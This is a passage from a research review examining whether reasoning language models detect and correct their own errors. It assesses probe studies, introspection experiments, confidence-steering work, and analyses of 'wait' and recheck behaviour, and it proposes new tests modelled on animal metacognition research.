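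However, a probe can score well by detecting only how hard a problem is. Suppose half of the problems are easy, with 95% of answers correct, and half are hard, with 55% correct. A probe that gives all answers to easy problems one high score and all answers to hard problems one low score has an AUC of 0.77, even though it uses no information about any particular answer. Anyone who can recognise a hard problem could do as well. A reader can also see in the text how many times the model has reached an answer, and an answer reached three times by different routes is more likely to be right than one reached once.

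The probes also transferred unevenly between tasks. One trained on school maths had an AUC of 0.80 on harder maths but only 0.56 on logic puzzles. A probe trained on the puzzles themselves reached only 0.67 on them. If the maths probe had detected a general signal of error, it should have transferred better to the puzzles.

In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding activations predicted errors only slightly better than using the output alone. On multiple-choice questions, activations raised the AUC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a second task, which depended on whether an identifier existed in a fixed knowledge base, the gains were 0.002 and 0.004. That task left little room for improvement because the identifier alone predicted Qwen's errors with an AUC of 0.98.

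### Could another model tell just as well?

A stricter test compares a model's activations with another model's. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, did this with Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1-8B and Gemma 2-9B. They trained probes to predict whether Qwen, for example, would answer a question correctly. One probe read Qwen's activations as it processed the question, and others read Llama's or Gemma's. Overall, probes that read a model's own activations did not predict its correctness consistently better than probes that read another model's.

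But the models usually succeeded or failed on the same questions, so a sign that Llama would fail was often a sign that Qwen would too. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked separately at questions that only one model got right. On these, a model's own activations now gave an advantage of about 5% for factual questions, but still none for maths. This makes sense if models differ mainly in which facts they have learned, while a hard calculation is hard for all of them.

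The 5% gap may overstate how much a model's activations reveal about that model. On these questions, one model succeeds exactly when the other fails, so any information in the other model's activations about its own success makes a probe that reads them worse at predicting the first model's result. Still, the gap implies that at least one of the two models has some private information about itself.

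The maths result doesn't rule out a private signal behind rechecks. The probes used only activations from the question, before the model had written anything, and none of the three models was a reasoning model. A mistake halfway through a calculation could leave a trace in the activations that can't be predicted from the question.

Researchers also dispute whether models can use privileged access, meaning knowledge of themselves that an outsider couldn't work out. According to Ashuach and colleagues, Binder and colleagues found that models trained on their own behaviour predicted their own hypothetical choices better than other models did, but the advantage was often limited to simple settings and did not consistently extend to unfamiliar tasks. Song and colleagues are more sceptical, and titled one of their 2025 papers *Language models fail to introspect about their knowledge of language*.

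Ackerman (2025) notes in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* that both teams define introspection by contrasting what only the model can know with what a third party could know. They therefore disagree more about what models can do than about what counts as introspection. Neither result would show that a model uses knowledge only it can have when it writes "wait".

### Two games modelled on animal tests

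Ackerman designed two games that test whether models act on what they know about themselves. In the Delegate Game, a model first answers a set of questions, which serve as forced trials. It then sees how a teammate did on 50 other questions. For each new question, it can answer or hand it to the teammate, aiming to maximise the team's score.

A model that monitors itself should hand over the questions it got wrong the first time. But a model could also do this without monitoring itself, by recognising hard topics, so Ackerman controlled for topic, question length and, where available, human ratings of difficulty. Where possible, Ackerman also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

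Many models still passed on more of the questions they had got wrong. But the partial correlation, the correlation left after the controls, did not exceed 0.3 for any model on any of the four question sets. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for 9% of the variation.

The relationship was stronger with the entropy of the model's probabilities for the possible answers, with a partial correlation of nearly 0.5 in the best model. Entropy is a more sensitive measure because a model can be unsure and still be right.

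Models seemed to do worse in thinking mode, where they reason before they answer. Ackerman points out that after reasoning, they put almost all their probability on one option, which leaves little variation in entropy for their decisions to correlate with. The weaker result may therefore come from the measure, so it doesn't show that reasoning removes the signal.

Surface cues often predicted the models' decisions at least as well as confidence did, and some cues were misleading. Several models were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the team more accurate than its better member, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the question sets.

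The game also allows for response competition, because a model may choose between its possible answers and "delegate" at the same time. Ackerman therefore ran a version in which the model first decided only whether to answer, much as Hampton's monkeys decided before the test appeared. The relationship with entropy weakened, but most of the models tested still showed it. Unlike the monkeys, the models could see the question when they decided.

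In the Second Chance Game, a model is told that its earlier answer was wrong and has to choose a different one, but it can't see what it answered before. With no written mistake to react to, the model has to work out what it would have said to avoid repeating it. Ackerman compared how often models changed their answers in this game with how often they did so when told only that the earlier response had been lost.

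Many models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, but the best made only about half of the changes they should have. Some might have just been answering more randomly. For GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Ackerman ruled out random guessing, choosing implausible options and adding noise on both question sets analysed. But another model might also be able to guess which wrong answer was most tempting, so these models weren't necessarily using private knowledge. The game tests whether a model can anticipate its answer, not whether it can tell that the answer is wrong.

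Ackerman's newest models date from August 2025 and include Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 without thinking. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, tested somewhat newer ones. They asked trivia questions and, in a separate context, asked whether the model knew the answer. Here a hit means claiming to know an answer that the model gets right, and a false alarm means claiming to know one that it gets wrong. The rates below are calculated from their results:

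| Model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 95% | 77% | 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 53% | 0.95 |

The two models separated known from unknown answers equally well, but Claude was less likely to report knowing an answer. Gemini 3 Flash had a d' of 0.68. All three models are about a year old, so these figures may not hold for newer versions.

A model could achieve this d' partly by noticing that a question is obscure. To control for that, Park and colleagues taught small open models invented facts and then trained them to judge their knowledge of ordinary trivia. The models also got better at judging their knowledge of the invented facts. Someone who saw only a question about an invented fact would think it unanswerable, so this improvement is better evidence for a private signal, though only in models trained to report what they know.

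### Changing a model's confidence

In the games, confidence and behaviour are correlated, but something else could affect both. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tried to change confidence directly. They gave Gemma 3 27B factual questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain. Without intervention, the model abstained 28.2% of the time.

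The researchers took 50 questions that Gemma answered correctly: 25 on which it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which it only slightly preferred it. They subtracted one group's average activations from the other's, then pushed the activations on new questions along the resulting direction. Pushing towards low confidence raised the abstention rate to 66.5%, and pushing towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

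These activations clearly affect whether Gemma abstains, but it is less clear that they represent confidence in being right, because the researchers chose the direction by how much Gemma preferred answering to abstaining. Pushing the activations along that direction may simply make abstaining less attractive. In a further analysis, the researchers attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence from abstaining to the answers. But Gemma always picked the option with the highest probability, so that shift is almost the same as the choice it is supposed to explain.

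Gemma's accuracy also suggests that the steering had little to do with errors. With the strongest push towards low confidence, Gemma answered 33.5% of the questions and got 59.2% of those right. With the strongest push towards high confidence, it answered 93% and got 53.7% of those right. If the steering changed only whether Gemma answered, it would have got about 51% of the questions that the low-confidence push made it skip right, which is not far below its accuracy on the ones it still answered.

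Kumaran and colleagues avoided the problem of choosing a direction in an experiment with GPT-4o. They measured the model's confidence in its answers before offering it the option to abstain. That confidence predicted its later abstentions, with an effect about ten times as large as that of question difficulty or any other feature they tested.

Confidence can guide behaviour without being very accurate. Gemma's activations just before it answered separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of only 0.59, and Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model relies on confidence rather than on privileged access to correctness. They tested models that answered without written reasoning, and they leave open whether confidence also makes reasoning models verify a step or backtrack.

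### Confidence and inflection points

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) come closest to answering this question in *Reasoning Theater*. They trained probes on the activations of two 2025 reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, to predict at each stage of the reasoning which of four options the model would finally choose. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to mark inflection points, where the reasoning model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation.

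On MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, the researchers separated out the responses in which the probe was at least 90% confident from beginning to end. There were 215 of these among R1's 522 responses and 124 among GPT-OSS's 514. The table shows the number of inflection points per step:

| Inflection point | R1, always confident | R1, other | GPT-OSS, always confident | GPT-OSS, other |
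|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 0.015 | 0.033 | 0.043 | 0.068 |
| Realisation | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| Backtracking | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.016 |
| All | 0.020 | 0.045 | 0.053 | 0.096 |

Inflection points were about twice as frequent in responses where the probe shows large shifts in belief as in those where it was confident throughout, so Boppana and colleagues' claim that they occur "almost exclusively" in the former is too strong. If R1's overall rate of 0.038 per step is an average over all steps, roughly 15% of its inflection points came in responses where the probe was confident throughout.

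The difference also fits the cue account, because it is a difference between questions. Suppose R1 writes an inflection point in 1% of steps on easy-looking questions and 6% on hard-looking ones, whatever its internal confidence. Suppose also that easy-looking questions supply 80% of the steps in the always-confident responses and 30% in the others. The rates would then be exactly 0.020 and 0.045. R1's inflection points would depend on how the question looks, and the probe's confidence on easy questions would have a separate cause. Comparing several responses to the same question would rule out this explanation.

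If a drop in confidence prompts a recheck, the two should also occur close together. Boppana and colleagues defined a belief shift as a change of at least 20% in the probability of the leading answer from one step to the next, and looked for inflection points within 10 steps of each shift. R1 reconsidered about twice as often after a shift as otherwise on MMLU, but not on GPQA, a harder set of science questions. GPT-OSS's inflection points sometimes seemed to come before the shifts, and the results changed considerably with the size of the window and the threshold. The researchers conclude that belief shifts and inflection points have no consistent local relationship.

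A belief shift is also different from an error. The probe predicts which answer the model will give, so it can assign high confidence to a wrong one. If that confidence stayed high throughout, the model's failure to recheck would look like good monitoring.

They also found that, on MMLU, the probe could predict R1's final answer well before Gemini could from the written reasoning. This isn't clear evidence of private information, because the researchers had told Gemini not to solve the question. A reader free to solve it could often have predicted R1's answer from the question alone, as Hampton's friend could predict who would be able to answer a six-year-old.

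Models also write rechecks after they have settled on an answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) stopped the reasoning of gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B after each sentence and asked for an answer. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, which on average came around the middle of the trace. Gemma's jump often came within the first quarter. After the jump, gpt-oss-20b still frequently hedged and rechecked, although its confidence in the answer hardly changed.

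Low confidence in the answer can't easily explain those later rechecks, which seems to count against the monitoring account. But as with the late waits that Hwang and colleagues described, the model may still have low confidence in a particular step or be checking as a precaution. Scalena and colleagues found that probes could detect from the activations whether a model had reached its final answer, so the activations contained information that could have stopped the rechecking.

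### What happens just before "wait"

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, studied the activations immediately before the word "wait" in a version of Llama 8B fine-tuned on R1's solutions. They broke these activations down into 32,768 features, or recurring patterns, and picked out the 50 that most raised the probability of "wait" and the 50 that most lowered it.

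Strengthening a feature that promotes "wait" often made the model repeat the word endlessly, and weakening it made the word disappear. Some other features made the model start again, express uncertainty or wrap up. The researchers illustrate these changes with a single problem, about three primes that add up to 100. They also strengthened four of the features, one at a time, on 100 other maths problems and had an AI judge score how well the responses showed the expected behaviour. The scores ranged from 31 to 83, though the researchers think they are too low. Accuracy stayed close to its usual 81% with three of the features but fell to 61% with the fourth, which promotes "wait".

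In the small R1-trained model that Zhu and colleagues studied, activations just before "wait" also differed from those at similar punctuation marks with no reflection in the next 100 tokens. The base model's activations showed the same difference. The researchers could make either model reflect more or less by adding the average difference to its activations or subtracting it.

Neither experiment favours the monitoring account over habit, because a habit also has internal causes. If a model had learned to write "wait" after every third sentence, its activations would differ before the word, and strengthening that difference would produce more waits. Evidence for the monitoring account would need to show that the features are more active before "wait" when the preceding step is wrong, and that they differ even when the visible text is the same.

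Researchers have found part of the mechanism a model uses to check its answers in one narrow task. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) used R1's training recipe to teach a model Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. They could stop the model from verifying its answers by disabling as few as three attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. The heads mainly responsible attend to the previous token. A Countdown answer can be checked from the visible text alone, because both the target and the model's total appear there.

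## Do rechecks change the answer?

A model can recheck a step after making an error and still not correct it. Monitoring can influence control at two points, first when the model starts a recheck because a step is doubtful, and then when it changes the step because of what the recheck finds.

### Most rechecks confirm

In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 label the steps in maths solutions by four open-weight reasoning models. Often about a third of the steps commented on the model's own reasoning, either proposing a new approach or checking an earlier result. About 85–95% of the checks left the result unchanged. A person who independently labelled 1,000 of these steps found 54 checks that corrected an error and 428 (89%) that did not.

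In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what eight reasoning models do after they reach an answer. They used an AI extractor to mark each line that stated an answer in 3,427 maths solutions per model. Over 90% of the passages between one stated answer and the next left the answer unchanged, and usually under 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one.

The "confirmatory" label covers two different kinds of recheck, so these figures are weaker evidence that rechecking is a habit than they appear. Long and colleagues told GPT-5 to apply the label both to checks of correct steps and to checks that missed a real error. A check of a correct step is a false alarm, but a check that missed an error is a hit that didn't lead to a correction, so it could reflect good monitoring and poor control.

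### A good alarm also mostly confirms

As in the first section's example, a model that makes few errors can recheck them much more often than correct steps and still mostly confirm. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 steps are wrong, and compare a model that has the hit and false-alarm rates of OLMo-3 after training with one that rechecks 28% of steps at random:

| Model | Wrong steps rechecked | Correct steps rechecked | Share of rechecks on correct steps |
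|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3's rates (73.7% and 25.4%) | 37 of 50 | 241 of 950 | 87% |
| Random rechecks (28%) | 14 of 50 | 266 of 950 | 95% |

Both shares fall within the range that Long and colleagues found. If the first model fixed only half of the wrong steps it rechecked, 93% of its rechecks would count as confirmatory. If 15% of all steps were wrong, 85% of random rechecks would land on correct steps, which would look better than the sensitive model's 87%. The share of confirmations is therefore weak evidence about monitoring unless one also knows how many steps were wrong.

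The example combines OLMo-3's rates, which come from planted errors, with figures from Long and colleagues, who studied other models that made their own errors. The 5% error rate is invented. The share of confirmations also depends on the sample. When Long and colleagues collected 10,000 checks from older competition problems, GPT-5 labelled about 30% of them necessary.

### How many wrong answers get repaired

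A better measure of control is the share of errors that a model goes on to fix. Kang and colleagues emphasise that accuracy rose by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points on average between the first answer and the last. But a model that is usually right the first time has little room to improve. The table gives their results for two models, with the net share of wrong first answers repaired (those made right, minus right ones made wrong):

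| Problems | DeepSeek-R1-0528, first → final | Repaired | Qwen3-8B, first → final | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 95.2% → 98.4% | 67% | 92.2% → 97.4% | 67% |
| Olympiad Bench | 78.4% → 82.6% | 19% | 72.7% → 80.3% | 28% |
| AMC | 96.4% → 95.8% | None | 91.6% → 92.8% | 14% |
| AIME 2025 | 85.8% → 86.2% | 3% | 67.9% → 70.8% | 9% |
| AIME 2024 | 89.6% → 90.0% | 4% | 81.7% → 82.1% | 2% |

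On MATH-500, the easiest set, both models corrected two thirds of their wrong first answers. Some of these corrections may not be real, because human checkers found about 6% of the extractor's answers faulty, and only 4.8% of R1's first answers were wrong. When Kang and colleagues used a separately trained detector to stop Qwen3-8B at its first answer, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 was 94.4% instead of 97.4%. By this lower estimate, continuing fixed just over half of the errors.

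The models repaired few errors on the hardest problems, but they may have detected more than they repaired. A student may be fairly sure that a proof is wrong without being able to write a correct one.

Training on examples of successful correction did not make two small models better at correcting their answers. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned the models on solutions to the same problems, with anywhere from none to all of the solutions containing a correction. Whatever the share, the Llama model followed a wrong answer with a right one 5–6% of the time, and the Qwen model did so about 4% of the time. In two other models, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of first answers by 4.6 and 7.7 points but increased the gain from later reflection by only 0.3 and 0.1 points.

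However, Kang and colleagues count only rechecks made after a model has stated an answer. If a model writes 25 in the counting problem, corrects it to 20 and then reaches the right total, they treat the correction as part of its first answer. Better rechecks during the calculation could therefore explain part of the improvement in first answers.

Both teams also found that models reflected more on easier problems. Magistral Small, for example, stated an answer 9.3 times per solution on MATH-500 and 3.9 times on AIME 2024. The teams take this as a sign that reflection is poorly matched to difficulty. It is also evidence against a simple cue account, in which models recheck more when a problem looks harder. But Call's apes also looked unnecessarily more often when looking was easy, and rechecking a short calculation takes a model fewer tokens than rechecking a long one.

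### Altering the text of a check

Comparing first and final answers can't show whether the text of a recheck made the difference. To find out, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, altered individual steps and measured the effect on the model's answer:

1. They cut a solution off after a step, had the model answer immediately, and recorded the probability of the answer it gave at the end of the full solution.
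2. They changed the numbers in that step by 1 to 3 and measured how far the probability moved.
3. They repeated the comparison after changing the numbers in all the earlier steps as well.

A step's score is the average size of the two effects:

score = ½ × (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|)

A score of 0.005 or less means that the step hardly affects the answer. On a standard set of maths problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps scored this low, as did about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Most of these steps were calculations, but some were checks. In one solution, a smaller Nemotron model simplified an expression to cot *x*, then worked through it again. Altering the second pass changed the probability of cot *x* by less than one part in a hundred billion.

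Zhao and colleagues call such steps "decorative", but a useful check can also score low. If a model already gives its answer a probability of 0.999, a check that confirms the answer can raise this by at most 0.001, which is below the threshold. Altering the check may also have little effect, because a model with several correct lines in its context has good reason to disregard one garbled line. The method also requires an immediate answer, so it misses any further checking that a discrepancy would have prompted.

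The comparison with altered earlier steps is more revealing, because a correct check then has an error to fix. Zhao and colleagues found cases in which the model ignored the check and followed the altered steps to a wrong answer. This is a failure of control, since the correction was available in the text. When they pushed the model's activations in a direction typical of influential steps, it answered correctly in up to about 51% of these cases. Part of that effect may come simply from disturbing the model, since random pushes of the same size in a related test turned between 21% and 77% of wrong answers into right ones, depending on the model and the problems.

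### Steps after the answer is settled

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) reach a stronger conclusion in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*. They examined 1,704 steps from 314 solutions in which the model seemed to have settled on an answer before the text reached it. The answer did not change during any of these steps. They argue that the steps must be empty continuation, because real verification would have led to a revision at least occasionally.

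The way they selected the steps nearly guarantees this result. At each step, they estimated the probability of the correct answer from the model's activations, and they treated the model as committed if that probability was above 0.3. They then selected steps in which the probability changed by less than 0.02. Such a step can end a commitment only if the probability starts between 0.3 and 0.32, and the average was 0.85. Solutions contained 5.4 of these steps on average, so even if every change had been downward, together they would typically have lowered the probability by less than 0.11.

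A second problem is that the models in these solutions already favoured the correct answer, since that is the answer the estimate tracks, so a sound check would not have changed it.

Li and colleagues also ran two experiments that don't depend on whether the answer changed. In the first, they cut solutions off at a selected step and had the model answer. It was right 7.8 percentage points more often than when they cut at a random step, and 2.8 points more often than when they cut one or two steps away. But they used the selected step where the correct answer was most probable, which gives it an advantage whatever the later text contributes. On MATH-500 and a set of science questions, accuracy was the same as when they cut nearby.

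The second experiment replaced the text of a selected step with text from another solution. Accuracy fell by only 0.2 points, compared with about 2 points when other steps were replaced. This is better evidence that the selected text contributed little to the answer, but it still can't distinguish an empty step from a careful check that found nothing wrong.

Forcing a model to recheck its work could help or harm accuracy, as in d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's experiment. When Li and colleagues added "Wait, let me verify each step" and had the models continue, one model's accuracy on logical deduction rose from 27.5% to 77.5%, while another model's accuracy on a different logic task fell from 87.5% to 65%.

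### Banning the word and stopping the check

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) prevented models from writing recheck markers in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*. They reduced the probability of 17 words, including "wait", "hmm", "check" and "verify", to almost zero. On three sets of competition problems, solutions by three large reasoning models became 13–31% shorter, and changes in accuracy ranged from −2.7 to +6.0 points. They conclude that explicit self-reflection is not essential for advanced reasoning.

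The ban removed words such as "wait", but it did not necessarily stop the models from rechecking their work. In one example, Qwen3-32B still discarded a false root and tested its solution in both original equations. *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) also reports that models continued to verify and revise their work without these words. Merely telling models to avoid such words could even make "wait" more common.

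A successful ban therefore shows that a model can do without a particular word, but not that it can do without checking or that its checks were a habit. Wang and colleagues suggest that the ban raises the threshold for self-reflection, which would mean a higher criterion. That is plausible, but testing it would require hit and false-alarm rates for rechecks with and without the markers.

The ban did more harm to three smaller Qwen3 models that had learned from other models' solutions, which lost more than 12 points on AIME 2025. These models may have depended on the markers to begin a check because they had learned the two together. The ban also covered words such as "but", "however", "now" and "any", so it may have disrupted ordinary reasoning too.

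Long and colleagues used software that detected when a model began a check and inserted a sentence saying that the result needed no further checking. (A plain "No need to check" was less effective, and the model sometimes wrote another "Wait" after it.) Average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.5 points in the three models they tested. In a second version, the software interrupted only if at least 80% of the most similar checks in its records had been unnecessary. Average accuracy then changed by −0.9 to +0.6 points, and Qwen3-8B's solutions were 8.6% shorter, compared with 11.4% in the first version.

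The software found similar checks by matching the text just before them. So public cues were enough to identify many checks that the model started but could safely have skipped.

Both teams tested QwQ-32B on the same three competitions, which allows a rough comparison of the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Intervention on QwQ-32B | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
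| Ban the markers | +4.3 | −2.0 | +1.3 |
| Interrupt every check | −3.8 | −0.4 | −4.4 |
| Interrupt checks that look unnecessary | −2.5 | +4.2 | −2.9 |

On average, banning the words raised accuracy by 1.2 points, and interrupting every check lowered it by 2.9. We would expect this if the checks helped and the words did not. But each competition has only 30 or 40 problems, so these changes amount to about one problem per competition. Some of the loss may come from the inserted sentence, which gives false reassurance whenever the step is wrong.

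### Which combinations remain possible

The results look different depending on whether one asks what starts a recheck or what the model does with the outcome. Four simple models would produce the following:

| What starts a recheck | Response to what it turns up | Mostly confirms | Stopping rechecks lowers accuracy | Ignores correct checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A signal of likely error | Changes the answer | Yes, if errors are rare | Yes | No |
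| A signal of likely error | None | Yes | No | Yes |
| Habit | Changes the answer | Yes, if errors are rare | Yes | No |
| Habit | None | Yes | No | Yes |

Real models seem to fall between these extremes. They repair some wrong answers and lose a little accuracy when software stops their checks, so they must sometimes act on the results. Zhao and colleagues' altered solutions show that models sometimes fail to do so.

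None of these results shows what starts the rechecks, because either a habit or a signal of likely error would produce them. The results with planted errors are evidence against a pure habit in OLMo-3, but Long and colleagues did not include that model when they measured what would be lost by stopping the checks.

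## Which animal tests can be run on a reasoning model?

Kou and colleagues planted errors in partial solutions so they could tell whether a recheck followed an error. But the errors were visible to the model, and it hadn't made them itself. Animal researchers have handled similar problems by hiding cues, making them misleading, moving animals to new tasks and making it harder to look. Five of their methods suggest tests for reasoning models. These tests are proposals, though researchers have already run something close to parts of them.

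| Test | Monitoring account | Cue account | Habit account | Open weights needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of a model learn different facts | Each copy rechecks more on facts it hasn't learned | Both copies recheck equally | Both copies recheck equally | Yes |
| A second model reads the same trace | Rechecks predict errors that the reader misses | Rechecks add nothing to the reader's predictions | Rechecks are unrelated to errors | No, but the full trace must be visible |
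| The model bets in an unfamiliar domain | Rechecked answers get lower bets, even among attempts at one question | Rechecks and bets agree only across questions | Rechecks and bets are unrelated | No |
| A feature stops predicting error | Rechecks follow errors | Rechecks follow the feature | Rechecks follow neither | Yes |
| Rechecks have a price | Needless rechecks fall first | Rechecks fall first on easy-looking problems | Rechecks fall evenly | Only if training imposes the price |

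Outsiders can't run most of these tests on the strongest models, because some involve retraining and closed models offer limited access. Napa, Singh and colleagues point out in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) that the interfaces of proprietary frontier models don't let users supply the beginning of the reasoning. So outsiders also can't run versions of these tests in which a model continues an edited trace.

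### Two copies that know different things

Hampton's monkeys declined more memory tests when no sample had appeared, but they could easily see that it was missing. A model can lack a fact without anything in the question giving this away. The test would go as follows:

1. Write 200 facts about invented places, such as "Orvelle is 340 km from the port of Dask".
2. Fine-tune one copy of a reasoning model on facts 1–100 and another copy on facts 101–200.
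3. Use direct questions to find out which facts each copy has learned, and make sure that both copies still recheck ordinary maths problems about as often as before.
4. Give both copies the same 200 multi-step problems, one for each fact. For example: "A lorry drives from Orvelle to Dask and back three times at 60 km/h. How many hours does it drive?"
5. Record whether each solution contains a recheck.

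The table shows invented results for four possible models. Copy A has learned facts 1–100 and copy B the rest:

| What drives rechecks | Copy A, facts 1–100 | Copy A, facts 101–200 | Copy B, facts 1–100 | Copy B, facts 101–200 | Unlearned minus learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | 20% | 50% | 50% | 20% | +30 points |
| Features of the question | 40% | 30% | 40% | 30% | 0 |
| Features of the question, and copy B rechecks more | 40% | 30% | 50% | 40% | 0 |
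| Habit | 35% | 35% | 35% | 35% | 0 |

The last column subtracts the average rate for learned facts from the average rate for unlearned ones. In the second row, the problems about facts 1–100 look harder, so both copies recheck them more. Copy A learned these facts and copy B didn't, so both averages rise by the same amount and the difference stays the same. The third row shows that a general difference between the copies also cancels out. The test can provide evidence against both the cue account and the habit account, but it can't distinguish between them.

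A copy might also recheck more often because a name is unfamiliar. "Orvelle" appears many times in copy A's training text but never in copy B's. To control for this, copy A's training text could mention 50 other towns just as often, and just as confidently, without saying how far they are from anywhere. Suppose copy A rechecks 20% of problems about distances it has learned, 45% of those about familiar towns whose distances it never learned, and 50% of those about towns that never appeared in its training text. Then 25 points of the 30-point difference come from not knowing the answer and 5 from the unfamiliar name. If the middle figure were 25%, most of the difference would come from the name.

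A copy could also react to signs of uncertainty in its own writing. If it doesn't know the distance, it might write "Orvelle is perhaps 300 km from Dask" and then respond to that "perhaps". A stricter version has both copies continue the same opening, such as "Orvelle is 340 km from Dask, so a return trip is 680 km." If copy B writes "wait" more often in the next two sentences, the visible text can't be the reason. When the opening gives a false distance, such as 290 km, copy A should recheck more than it does after the true one, and copy B should not.

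The copies are unlikely to treat such an opening as foreign. Napa and colleagues tested whether four open reasoning models could tell if someone had edited their reasoning. When warned that this might have happened, the models were usually only a little better than chance. Without the warning, they did no better than chance.

The main weakness is that a positive result would show that the copy has private information, but not how it uses that information. A copy that has learned the distance has a strong tendency to write "340". The other copy has no strong tendency to write any number, so it could write "wait" just because no number competes strongly with it, which is response competition again. A positive result would still count against explanations based on the question alone, but Crystal and Foote would deny that it showed metacognition.

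Park and colleagues ran part of this test in their experiment with invented facts. They taught one small model half of the questions and answers, which raised its accuracy on the full set from 1.45% to 51.64%. However, its d' for reporting which answers it knew was only 0.20. After the training on ordinary trivia, d' rose to 0.65.

That second figure seems to rest on very few answers. The model's reports matched its actual success 48.97% of the time, and answering "no" every time would have scored 48.91%, so it must have said "yes" very rarely. Park and colleagues also tested direct reports rather than rechecks, and they had no second copy of the model with the opposite knowledge.

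### A second model reading the same trace

Researchers can use a second model as an outside observer to test whether a model's rechecks rely only on public cues. They would cut each trace just before the point where a recheck might begin, give the second model the text so far, and ask it how likely the last step is to be wrong. They would then test whether adding the first model's rechecks to these estimates improves predictions of its errors.

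Suppose the second model gives 1,000 steps the same 10% chance of being wrong, and 100 of them are wrong. If the first model rechecks 40 of the 100 wrong steps (40%) and 180 of the 900 correct ones (20%), its rechecks contain information that the second model missed. If it rechecks 20% of both, its rechecks add no information. This comparison is fairer than asking which model predicts errors better overall, because the second model can give any probability, while the first either rechecks or doesn't.

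Nobody appears to have run this comparison on rechecks. Several studies have compared a model's activations with readers of its text. They show that the design's main weakness is that a poor reader can make almost any signal look private.

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), Yuan, Su and colleagues predicted from the first step of a small model's solution whether its final answer would be wrong. A probe on the activations had an AUC of 0.79, while a classifier based only on which words appeared in the step had 0.59. They conclude that the model conceals what it knows about its errors. But the classifier couldn't do the maths, so the gap doesn't show that a competent reader would have missed the same errors.

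The probe may also have detected hard problems. To control for that, Yuan and colleagues compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. The probe generally gave wrong solutions higher error scores in ordinary models. In the one reasoning model, which was fine-tuned on R1's solutions, it gave wrong solutions slightly lower scores than right ones, though only 14 problems had both.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that when models wrote their own answers, a simple baseline using ten features of the visible answer matched or beat probes on the activations. To rule out such surface cues, the researchers gave a model a task in which an ant moves around a grid and a sentence states where it ends up. The sentence alone didn't reveal whether the stated position was right. On short paths, the probe scored 0.70, compared with 0.59 for the model's own preference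 between the answers. On paths too long for the model to follow silently, the probe detected almost no signal.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compares how well surface features and activations predict correctness, separately and together. The same comparison would suit rechecks well. In one test, surface features alone had an AUC of 0.709, activations alone had 0.683, and the two together had 0.758, so the activations added information that the surface features lacked.

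A good second reader should therefore be about as capable as the first model and should have studied its past errors. Such a reader might predict the model's behaviour as well as the model itself does. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models on the same records of how one of them behaved. The model described in the records predicted its own behaviour no better than the other model did. An earlier study of the same two models did find an advantage for self-prediction on a narrower task, so the question isn't settled.

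A panel of models could be even harder to beat. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026), Moran and Whiting asked 20 models whether they could solve each problem. In six of seven comparisons, the panel's average answer predicted a model's success better than 20 samples of that model's own judgement did. The models mostly agreed about which questions were hard, so one model's confidence predicted another model's success about as well as its own.

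A reader can also be too good for the test. If it solves every problem itself, it will spot every error, so rechecks can't add anything even if they draw on a private signal. The most useful steps are those that one model tends to get wrong and the other right. Ashuach and colleagues found that pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 75% of maths questions, so these steps are a minority.

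The first model could usefully serve as a reader too. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how often models corrected errors in their own output and the same errors when they came from someone else. On average, models failed to correct 64.5% of their own errors that they could otherwise fix. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced this failure rate by 89%. If a model finds an error as a reader that it didn't recheck as the author, it had enough information to detect the error, and its low hit rate would reflect a failure to start a check.

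### Bets in an unfamiliar domain

Kornell's monkeys learned to bet on one task and immediately bet sensibly on others. Researchers could train a reasoning model to bet on its trivia answers, then have it bet on its answers in a domain that its reinforcement learning didn't include, such as translating an invented language from a short glossary. If a signal of likely error drives both its rechecks and its bets, the two should agree in the new domain too. Researchers need to know what the reinforcement learning included, so models with published training data are the best subjects.

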